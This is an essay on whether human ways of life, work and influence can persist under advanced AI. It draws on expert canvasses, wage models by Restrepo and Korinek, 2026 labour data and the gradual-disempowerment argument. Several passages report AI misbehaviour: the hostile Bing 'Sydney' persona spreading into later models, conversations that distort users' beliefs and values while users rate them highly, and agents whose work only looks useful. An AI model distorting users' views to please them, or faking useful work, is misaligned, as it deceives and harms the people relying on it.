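# Human ways of life under advanced AI, and whether people must merge with machines to keep them

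## What it would mean for a human way of life to persist

A way of life is a set of practices, roles and standards that a group shares and passes on, including how its members earn a living, bring up children, worship, play and make decisions together. New machines have ended some practices before and left others almost untouched. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most tasks of economic or intellectual importance at least as well as skilled people, would put pressure on nearly all practices at once. This raises the questions of which practices could continue, under what conditions, and whether people would have to join themselves physically to machines to keep a place in such a world, as some technologists claim.

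Consider a woman who keeps the books for a building firm. She lives with her husband, two children and her elderly father, makes chairs in the garage, goes to church, plays hockey at weekends and votes. Suppose machines come to do all of this better than she does, or at least the parts anyone can measure.

Her job is the most exposed. Her employer pays her because the books have to be right and she gets them right for less than the alternatives would. Once a machine does it more cheaply, that reason disappears, and only lesser reasons might keep her employed, such as a law that requires a human signature, a client who likes dealing with her, or a loyal boss. Job loss was the dominant fear among 51,993 Americans YouGov surveyed for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

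In her family, by contrast, nobody chose her as the best available mother, so a machine that told better bedtime stories would not replace her. The danger at home is milder. Her family may come to prefer the machine's company some of the time. In a May 2026 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center, a research group at Elon University, found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. Some of those users would rather deal with the chatbot than with people.

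People still make chairs by hand because they enjoy it, although factories have long made them more cheaply. They need time, timber and someone to learn from. Church depends on belief and on enough other people attending. A hockey player needs twenty-one others and rules that keep machines off the pitch, just as marathon rules exclude motorcycles. The law gives people the vote without testing their judgement, so they would not lose it just because a machine had better judgement. But voting might become pointless if the important decisions were made elsewhere.

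So only the job rests directly on her being better or cheaper than the alternative. But her wage pays for the house, the timber and the hockey club, so they depend on the job too. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, Andy Opel, a professor of communications at Florida State University, thinks that people who no longer drew their identity from paid work could give more of themselves to care, creativity and one another, but only if everyone had food, housing, healthcare and education. He would secure these with a universal basic income (a regular payment to every person) funded by the proceeds of AI and robotics. He admits that the path there is unclear, given how concentrated wealth is.

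### Four senses of persistence

The claim that her way of life "persists" could mean four quite different things.

The weakest form of persistence is *survival*, which means that there are still people. The next is *possibility*, which means that anyone who wants to follow a practice still can. This takes permission, materials, free time and a teacher. A practice has *prevalence* if it remains common enough that a child comes across it without looking for it. People who live by a practice have *influence* if they keep some control over the laws, land and prices around them and over what schools teach.

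A way of life can remain available without being common or influential. Anyone with enough money and a field can still ride a horse, but few people do, and riders have little say in how a city lays out its streets. Prevalence and influence don't always go together either. Judges are rare but powerful, and one can imagine a country where everybody still goes to church, plays hockey and votes, but none of it decides anything important.

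Influence arguably matters most, because it protects the rest. People without it keep their practices only as long as whoever holds power tolerates them or has no better use for their land. A benevolent power might tolerate them forever, but they would have no way to make it do so.

### The machines, and how closely a person can join them

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people in practically every kind of thinking. This is a much stronger condition than advanced AI, which would match the bookkeeper and her accountant. Superintelligence would also outthink the people who write the tax code. *Alignment* means that an AI or an institution acts in line with what people want or need. The word is more often used for AI, but a ministry or a company can be badly aligned too.

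In March 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) that general-purpose AI systems matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks and experts in some fields, and the systems have improved since. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that by May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025.

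Those people are at the lowest of four levels of *integration*, or how closely a person is joined to machines. They use AI and can stop using it, but it still affects them. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users admitted that the models sometimes made them feel lazy or tempted them to cut corners, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers.

At the next level, a person wears a device that reads the brain from outside, such as an electroencephalography headset, whose electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Shops sell simple versions for meditation and sleep. Smart glasses with an AI assistant do not count, even if someone wears them constantly, because they do not read the brain. At the level after that, a person has a brain implant. Surgeons have placed electrodes in the brains of paralysed volunteers, who can move a cursor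 on a screen by trying to move a hand. At the last level, a person exists as a copied mind, a computer program that reproduces the working of their brain closely enough to behave as they would. Nobody lives this way. The closest neuroscientists have come is a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's whole brain, which is far from a running copy of a person.

*Merging* means integrating with machines, through an implant or a copied mind, in order to share the abilities of advanced AI. A paralysed man whose implant lets him use a cursor again has not merged, because he did not get it for that purpose. An *unenhanced person* has no implant or other alteration that raises mental ability above the human range, but may still use chatbots heavily.

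### What experts expect

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center has canvassed technology specialists about digital life for two decades, and its two latest canvasses asked how AI will affect people. For *Being Human in 2035*, it invited more than 2,000 developers, academics, consultants and policy people, most of them in the United States, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 301 answered at least part of the questionnaire, and each question received about 250 to 260 replies. Asked how much human capacities and behaviour would change by 2035, 61% chose "considerable" or "dramatic", the top two answers.

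On nine of twelve traits, more respondents expected mainly harm than mainly benefit. The split was 50% to 21% for the willingness to think deeply about complex concepts, 44% to 29% for individual agency, and 39% to 18% for identity, meaning and purpose. The widest gap, 48% to 10%, was for trust in widely shared values and cultural norms, which is also the trait closest to a way of life in the sense used here. More respondents expected mainly benefit than mainly harm for the other three traits, which were curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

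In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked ordinary American adults the same questions and weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, education, region and other traits. When asked whether AI would change "the essence of being human" for better or worse, the two groups answered as follows.

| By 2035, change will be | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for the better | 16% | 9% |
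| Mostly for the worse | 23% | 25% |
| Better and worse in fairly equal measure | 50% | 41% |
| Little or none | 6% | 5% |
| Don't know | 5% | 20% |

The second canvass ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The center invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 replied. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the results, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* gives the full percentages. About 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% within ten to twenty. 56% thought that by the date they had chosen, AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions. Respondents split almost evenly on whether people would like it, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction,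 32% the reverse and 33% equal amounts. Just over half thought most people would be somewhat or very resilient.

These results are not a forecast, and the center itself calls both canvasses nonscientific. Fewer than one in six of the first group of invitees replied, and fewer than one in ten of the second. Invitees could also pass the link on to others they thought would be interested. People who volunteer to write about the future of humanity presumably think that something big is coming, so the 82% may reflect who answered as much as it reflects AI. Respondents gave no probabilities, and nobody in 2035 will be able to check whether "the essence of being human" changed for the worse. The phrase "influence, guide or control" covers both a route planner and a dictator, so the answers don't separate mild influence from domination, which is the distinction someone worried about influence wants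 to see.

Wording matters in the public polls as well. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 64% of adults agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% thought it would free us to find greater purpose. Those figures add up to 100%, so there was no middle answer. On a separate question, whether people will keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, 46% were not confident and 15% were, with well over a third in between. Americans are worried, but the 64% figure probably overstates how settled their worry is.

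The essays are more useful than the percentages because respondents explain in them what they have in mind. Mikhail Samin, co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute in London, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that he expects people to "stop existing". Greg Sherwin, a technology consultant in Portugal whom Anderson and Rainie quote, predicts "analog communities" of people who choose mostly digital-free homes. Samin is talking about survival, while Sherwin takes it for granted and describes a life that remains possible but becomes rare. Michael Zimmer, who directs a data ethics center at Marquette University, rejects the premise. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Closing Thoughts*, he expects economic pressure, environmental costs and public resistance to limit AI to specialised tools for a decade or two. Only about 4% of respondents foresaw modest change or none,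 but in a sample like this one, that small share isn't evidence against his view.

### Four positions

If Zimmer is wrong and advanced AI does arrive, people could merge with it, live beside it unmerged, or accept being replaced by it. The Estonian computer scientist Jaak Tepandi leans toward merging. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection, the best he hopes for is an "integration of humans and artificial organisms". R. Ray Wang, who founded the firm Constellation Research, told the center that people have a right to remain "purely human without mods", though he also expects people with built-in AI to challenge the authority of those without it. Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, comes close to accepting replacement in the center's essays, where he describes human intelligence as a passing step in evolution.

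Aguirre proposes that governments forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines three properties, each at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at mental work). This is more precise than the common description "human-level AI", which leaves open which humans and which abilities. He argues that the combination would let machines replace people wholesale. He wants governments to encourage "Tool AI" instead, which may be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties and people can control it.

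Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would require developers to account for the computation they use to train and run large models. They would also set hard caps on that computation, through law and through security features in the chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm whether or not they were careless, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection. The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built or released them. Aguirre thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He does not mean the halt to be permanent, since humanity might one day decide to build something more powerful, deliberately and with better science.

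Two arguments support the halt. The first is that nobody can control a system they can neither understand nor predict, though this will not be decisive for someone who expects researchers to solve alignment. The second applies even if researchers succeed. Obedient superhuman AI could still draw most economic and social activity into systems run by a few giant companies, and people might then be safe and well fed but have no influence.

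The proposal has weak points. If researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation, a cap on computation will have to be lowered to keep limiting what AI can do. Rival states would have to agree, and Aguirre himself says that political will is what is missing. He also grants that Tool AI would be highly disruptive. Software that does a building firm's accounts superbly under one person's supervision is a tool by his definition, and a firm that bought it might keep only one of its five bookkeepers.

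## Whether human work keeps its price

A wage lets a household buy what strangers produce, whether or not those strangers care about the household. Work also gives people political influence and affects how content they are. But the bookkeeper's wage pays for the rest of her life, so that life depends first on how much employers will pay for a day of her work.

For most of history, land was scarce and labour was plentiful, so most people earned roughly what they needed to eat. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that industry made labour the scarce input, and that average returns to labour rose to about twenty times subsistence level. If machines can do human work, and factories can make more of those machines, labour stops being scarce. Korinek sees no reason why it should then keep its special place in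 the economy.

### The most an employer would pay

Suppose firms can rent AI by the day, and one unit, including whatever robot body the job needs, costs c dollars. Let aᵢ be the amount of good i that the unit makes in a day, and hᵢ the amount a person makes. A firm that wants a person's daily output of that good can get it by renting hᵢ/aᵢ of a unit, which costs c × hᵢ/aᵢ. It has no reason to pay the person more than that. She can choose the good for which the sum is largest, so

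wage ≤ c × (the largest hᵢ/aᵢ).

Suppose that in a day a unit of AI can produce either 100 financial reports or 50 care-hours, meaning hours of care that meet a fixed standard. The bookkeeper can produce one report or two care-hours. Her output is 1/100 of the AI's for reports and 2/50 for care, so she should go into care, and her wage is at most 0.04c.

| Daily cost of one unit of AI | Price of a report | Price of a care-hour | Most she can earn in a day |
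|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| $10 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

Optimists about human work often appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does, even if she is worse at making everything. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines AGI as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people. Even alongside such machines, the bookkeeper has a comparative advantage in care, because she gives up half a report for each hour of care she provides, while the AI gives up two reports. Care is the right job for her at either price of AI, but at the lower price it pays forty cents a day, so comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns.

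Her forty cents a day still buys two hours of care or four reports, because AI has made both cheaper, and she could only have written one report herself. She is no poorer in terms of what AI produces, but she will struggle to pay for things AI can't make more plentiful. If housing costs $30 a day, she can pay for it out of $40, but at forty cents a day she has to work 75 days to pay for one day of housing. Rents might fall too, but cheap AI doesn't create land, and the owners of AI will want land themselves.

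The ceiling applies only if buyers think the machine's output is as good as hers, the law lets them use the machine, and they can rent it at c.

### What would keep AI expensive

Since c is a market price, it stays high as long as people want more AI than anyone can supply. Chips, electricity, or land for data centres and power plants might limit the supply. Very valuable uses also hold the price up until supply catches up, because nobody would rent out a unit of AI for $10 a day to write reports if it could earn $1,000 a day designing drugs. The cap on computation that Aguirre proposes for safety reasons would probably also keep the price high.

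Which of these is scarce matters a great deal to a worker. A shortage of chips raises the ceiling on her wage without making bread or heating more expensive. A shortage of electricity or land raises both the ceiling and her bills. Better software lowers the ceiling in all of these cases. If it lets each unit produce twice as much of everything, her ceiling in dollars halves even though c is unchanged.

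### Wages when computing power grows without limit

The example takes c as given and follows one worker. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages across a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

His two large assumptions are that in every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power ("compute") can replace a person, and that compute grows without bound. The first is his definition of AGI, which Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for putting in economic terms. The definition requires only that replacement be feasible, so replacing a person might still be absurdly expensive. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and the owners of compute each earn what they add to output.

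Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its value climbs without limit. Growing food, producing energy, doing science and keeping order are likely examples. *Supplementary* work is work the economy can grow without. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and possibly academic economics.

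His main result is that AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. If people alone did some essential job, the amount of it would stay fixed, because the number of people is limited, while everything else expanded. Its price would then rise until using compute for it became worthwhile. This is consistent with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise completely, so AI need not leave some essential jobs entirely to people. In the theory, a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, as AI would here.

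Once AI does all the bottleneck work, compute and people simply add together. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output is

Y = A × (Q + the sum over all skills of CEU(s) × H(s)).

Q is the total amount of compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent" of a skill, is the compute needed to replace one person with that skill at the most computationally demanding task they do. A worker therefore earns A × CEU(s), the value of the compute she saves. This is the ceiling from the example, with A in place of c and CEU(s) in place of the largest hᵢ/aᵢ.

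People in supplementary jobs that AI leaves alone earn less than this ceiling. Their jobs are safe because so many people are available to do them that wages are too low to justify using compute instead. If the wage rose above the ceiling, firms would automate the job.

Labour's share of total income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, so eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. But he also cites an estimate that computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴, at which point all human brains together would amount to less than one part in 10²⁶. The 10⁵⁴ estimate doesn't deserve much weight, but labour's share would collapse even if computers reached only a tiny fraction of it.

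Restrepo argues that the total wage bill never falls below its level before AGI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If markets are efficient, such a move cannot raise output, so the workers must already be adding at least as much where they are. The result covers workers as a group, so people in a particular occupation, such as accountants, could still be ruined. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in an AI-free zone would need fields and electricity, and they would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo concedes this, but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. People who rent could still be worse off, because the returns to land go to its owners.

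How fast the change comes depends on whether compute or capable software is scarce. If software can already do a job but compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly, and each worker has time to move as AI takes over her tasks one by one. If compute is plentiful but the software isn't yet capable, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may earn a large wage premium, but they lose it suddenly when software can do the last of those tasks.

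Two papers deny that compute can replace people at everything essential. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI does. Without enough checking, firms would deploy AI agents whose work merely looks useful and eats away at the economy's capital. If only people could do the checking, it would be a bottleneck that stays human, and checkers would grow more valuable as AI spread. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar case for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines find many things hard that people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room. Suppose output is

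Y = A × (mental work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

and no amount of compute can do the physical part. Workers then receive the share β of all income forever. If β is 0.3, they get 30%, however much thinking the machines do, because thinking gets cheaper as fast as it gets more plentiful.

The algebra is fine, but it is a strong assumption that no amount of compute would let a robot do a plumber's job. That assumption would have to hold forever to preserve labour's share in the long run. Slow progress in robotics could still delay the fall in labour's share by some decades, which would matter enormously to the people alive during that time.

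### Rising wages before a fall

In Korinek's simplest model of AGI, machines are a perfect substitute for labour, so wages shrink as machines accumulate. In one simulation he has presented, though, wages first climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as the automated ones get cheaper. After that, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages plummet. The 80% figure depends on his assumptions, but the rise before the fall means that good wages today are weak evidence about wages later.

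Wages may recover after they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a case in which wages collapse to the returns to capital, then rise again because automated research speeds up technology enough to benefit workers too. They also expect fixed factors to eventually hold back both production and research, but their model does not combine this limit with the gains from automated research.

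*Don't write off human labor yet* contrasts Korinek with the economist David Autor, who studies the jobs that new technology creates. Autor's best evidence is that machines have made labour more valuable through most of modern history. Korinek replies that they did so while people were the scarce input, and that AGI would end that scarcity.

### Horses after the engine

The number of working horses rose and then fell in this way. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but goods still had to be carted to and from the station, so the number of horses went up. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts the peak in England at 3.25 million working horses in 1901. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to less than two million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and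 about 3 million in 1960.

Clark points out that every horse could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but tractors limited what that work was worth, and their oats took up land that had other uses.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own houses and pensions, and they can vote to tax the machines. Horses owned no share of the farms or tractor companies, and their owners chose how many to breed. But people are protected only to the extent that they have property or a government that still answers to them, so a young tenant with no savings has only the vote for protection.

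Most of the horses left in rich countries are kept for riding and racing, because their owners want a horse and wouldn't accept a motorbike instead.

### Buyers who want a person

In the same way, some buyers want a person to do the work. A machine cannot supply a sermon from a human priest at any price, so competition from machines no longer caps the price of that work. Korinek and Megan Juelfs call such jobs "nostalgic", meaning that "humans are hired merely for the fact of being human" (quoted in *Don't write off human labor yet*).

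Restrepo doubts that this preference is strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless system could match the best in the world, or keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He is persuasive about medicine, where the parent wants the child cured, but less so about a hockey coach or a live band, where the person is part of what the customer is buying.

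*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports experiments in which participants valued pictures labelled as AI-made less than those labelled as human-made, even when they said they could not tell the two kinds apart. But marking down a picture in a study costs participants nothing, so the results don't show that people would pay extra for human work year after year. A preference about art also may not carry over to work such as bookkeeping.

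The number of people such jobs could support depends on how much of their income buyers spend on human-only services. Labour received 52.8% of US nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). If AI multiplied output by ten, spending just over 5% of it on these services would match today's total wages. So the exception could be large, but most workers would be serving the machines' owners, and their jobs would last only as long as the owners preferred human service.

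### Income without a wage

People could instead receive the same 5% as a transfer. Korinek proposes taking "a small sliver" of the growing output and giving it to workers whose labour has lost value. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

Korinek and Juelfs argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that as wages fell, a planner who wanted the greatest total well-being would phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, since they lose least by stopping. Many welfare systems instead press these people to find work.

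If output does grow tenfold, affording the transfer will be easier than ensuring that it keeps being paid. An employer pays a bookkeeper because he needs her work, but a government that sends her a cheque can cut it without losing any output. Shares or a stake in a public fund would be somewhat safer, because it is usually legally harder to take property away than to cut a benefit. But people would have to acquire these assets while they still had wages to buy them or votes to demand them.

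### The labour market in 2026

So far nothing like a general collapse has happened. US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, 178,000 people left the workforce, and hourly pay rose 3% on the year, the smallest gain in almost six years. Meanwhile, spending on AI has created manual work, and factories and construction firms together added 21,000 jobs.

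Layoff announcements are mixed evidence too. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced US job cuts through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, a 160% increase, according to the same firm's data as reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). But an employer's stated reason is poor evidence, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to hiring too many people.

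The clearest damage is to people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. The gap was 13% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

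The researchers do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Similar patterns abroad make a cause specific to the United States less likely. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ clearly from that at other firms. In South Korea, employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in four years, and 94% of the loss was in highly exposed industries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Korea also has fewer young people each year, which must account for part of the fall.

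Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, warns in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs* (2026) that AI's effects so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five to fifteen years. He expects significant job losses over the coming decades but thinks most of the people affected will find new work. In one scenario he wrote with two colleagues, 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time. That would be a serious social problem, but far milder than the long-run outcomes Restrepo describes.

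The evidence on how AI affects pay conflicts. Black Enterprise reports an estimate by economists at the investment firm Apollo that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, and a critic at the Economic Policy Institute called the sample too small. By contrast, Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that the jobs site Indeed found a 5.7% premium in advertised pay for exposed jobs, which fell to 2.4% once the researchers allowed for seniority. The pay gap was widest for senior roles and much smaller at entry level, so the people now gaining from AI seem to be those who already had careers when it arrived.

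## What ties institutions to human needs once they can run without people

A government that no longer needed the bookkeeper's work could cut off her support and lose little by it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from income to nearly everything that institutions do for people. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step. It can happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone.

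People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A supermarket needs shoppers with money, an army needs soldiers who follow orders, and a song needs somebody to hum it. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

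AI could remove institutions' need for people. People would then lose much of their deliberate control over institutions, since a strike doesn't hurt an employer who can run the factory without the strikers. Institutions would follow their other incentives, including existing harmful ones, and AI would help them do so more effectively. People who lost influence in one domain would find it harder to keep influence in others. In the worst case, they could no longer get enough resources to stay alive.

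The argument depends on whether institutions treat people well because they need them. Need isn't enough by itself, since slave plantations needed their workers and treated them appallingly because the workers couldn't refuse. Nor is it always necessary, since rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and severely disabled people whose work they don't need. Still, pensioners vote and own property, and working people expect to be old one day. So the argument is strongest as a claim about leverage. People who can withhold something an institution needs can pressure it to treat them well, and AI would take that power away from nearly everyone.

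### The economy

Suppose a rival of the building firm lets AI keep its books, choose its suppliers and bid for contracts overnight. The firm has to do the same or lose work. It must also pay payroll tax on its employees, keep them safe and train them for years, whereas it can copy software at once. A local college sees the trend and closes its accounting course before the software can do all of an accountant's work. Fewer people could then take over from the machines, so the change becomes harder to reverse.

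The former bookkeepers then have less to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so firms today mostly make what households want. If wages disappear, more of the spending will come from AI-run firms that buy chips, power and land from each other, and businesses will shift toward supplying those firms.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, her household lives well on shares or a basic income but has less and less say in what the economy makes. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, so she might be unable to afford heating even though she can watch as many films as she likes for free.

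If humans own the AI firms, though, the profits still pay for things that humans want. According to the paper, owners would hand their decisions to AI because they couldn't keep up, and some AI systems might in effect own themselves. A more immediate danger is that a few people own nearly everything. Humans would still run the economy, but it would serve those few, and most people would have no part in running it.

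### The state

The bookkeeper pays income tax, and the state collects more of it if she is healthy and educated, so schools and clinics partly pay for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers made them more responsive to their subjects. If most revenue came from a few companies running AI, it would depend more on data centres and their electricity supply than on the health and education of people like her. A government short of money could close her children's school without hurting its future revenue, and it would lose little by ignoring parents who protested.

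The last check on a government is that its soldiers may refuse to shoot. In Petrograd in 1917, troops mutinied rather than keep firing on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Sympathy for a crowd wouldn't stop autonomous weapons from firing, and a government might use AI surveillance to find the organisers before a crowd formed.

A state could reach this point just by saving money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it wherever they can. Their staff get less practice, and eventually nobody knows enough to contest what the AI decides. Citizens could still vote and officials would keep their formal authority, but neither group would control much.

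A parliament could forbid this, but rival states that automated might become richer and better armed, and the government of a country that kept people in charge might feel it had to follow. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, who argues that competition forces states to adopt effective methods even when they are bad for people.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already rely largely on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a preview of institutions that can run without people. Rulers who sell oil can do without taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

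Qatar, which depends on gas and oil, fits the theory only in part. It doesn't tax wages, and it gives its citizens free schooling and healthcare. They are comfortable but have little political power, and in 2024 the country abolished elections to its legislature after holding them once. Migrants do most of the work, and the economy would stop without them, yet they are far worse off than the citizens. Until 2020 a migrant generally needed his employer's permission to change jobs. How well people fare in Qatar apparently depends more on whether the rulers count them as their own people than on whether the rulers need their labour.

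Norway treats its citizens well and lets them govern. It had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it struck oil, so citizens already controlled the state when the oil money arrived. The government saves its oil revenue in a public fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% of the fund a year. It still taxes people heavily. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall. It is weaker evidence that they could survive advanced AI, because Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and taxpayers.

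Alaska is closer to what advocates of a basic income have in mind. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and began paying residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund in 1982. When oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half. The dividend survived, but Alaskans' ability to vote didn't protect its size.

Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy in general. In 2001, Michael Ross compared countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. The cases at least suggest that citizens have a better chance of securing a share of AI revenue while their government still needs them.

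### Culture

Customs, ideas and songs have so far needed people to pass them on. A cult that starves its members eventually has no one left to spread it, which limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this limit. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, a destructive idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

A small example has already happened. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Other companies' models can now fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Nobody planned this, but Sydney spread because people found the character fascinating, so it still depended on a human audience.

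Human culture could also do well and still be marginal, leaving human ways of life possible but without influence. The paper compares this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures have little influence on the states around them.

### What AI has measurably changed

Researchers have found that language models affect people's speech, writing and beliefs, though most of the effects are modest. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues transcribed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that, after ChatGPT's release, speakers used words common in its output, such as "delve", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote. Using "delve" more often is harmless in itself, but the change shows that patterns in a model's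 language can spread into speech within a couple of years.

In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. This is relevant to ways of life because a writer who accepts a suggested phrase may leave out details that a local reader would have recognised.

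AI can also change opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people tended to argue the assistant's side, and their own views moved towards it in a survey straight afterwards, though the shift may not have lasted. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The model moved people towards the truth, but a company or government could use AI persuasion for other purposes.

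In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues studied a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from text those users have written. They suspected that over time this loop would narrow the range of ideas and might fix false beliefs in place. They simulated it with AI agents and analysed a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions of the model came out, and it stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or different tasks. A narrower range of requests to a chatbot also doesn't show that a society has become unable to change its beliefs.

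*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for signs that users might come to see reality falsely, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common when users discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users rated these conversations higher than others. This is worrying for the cultural argument because a company that trains its models to please users may also be training them to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in these ways. But the study measured the potential for harm and could not track what users did afterwards.

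### How one loss leads to another

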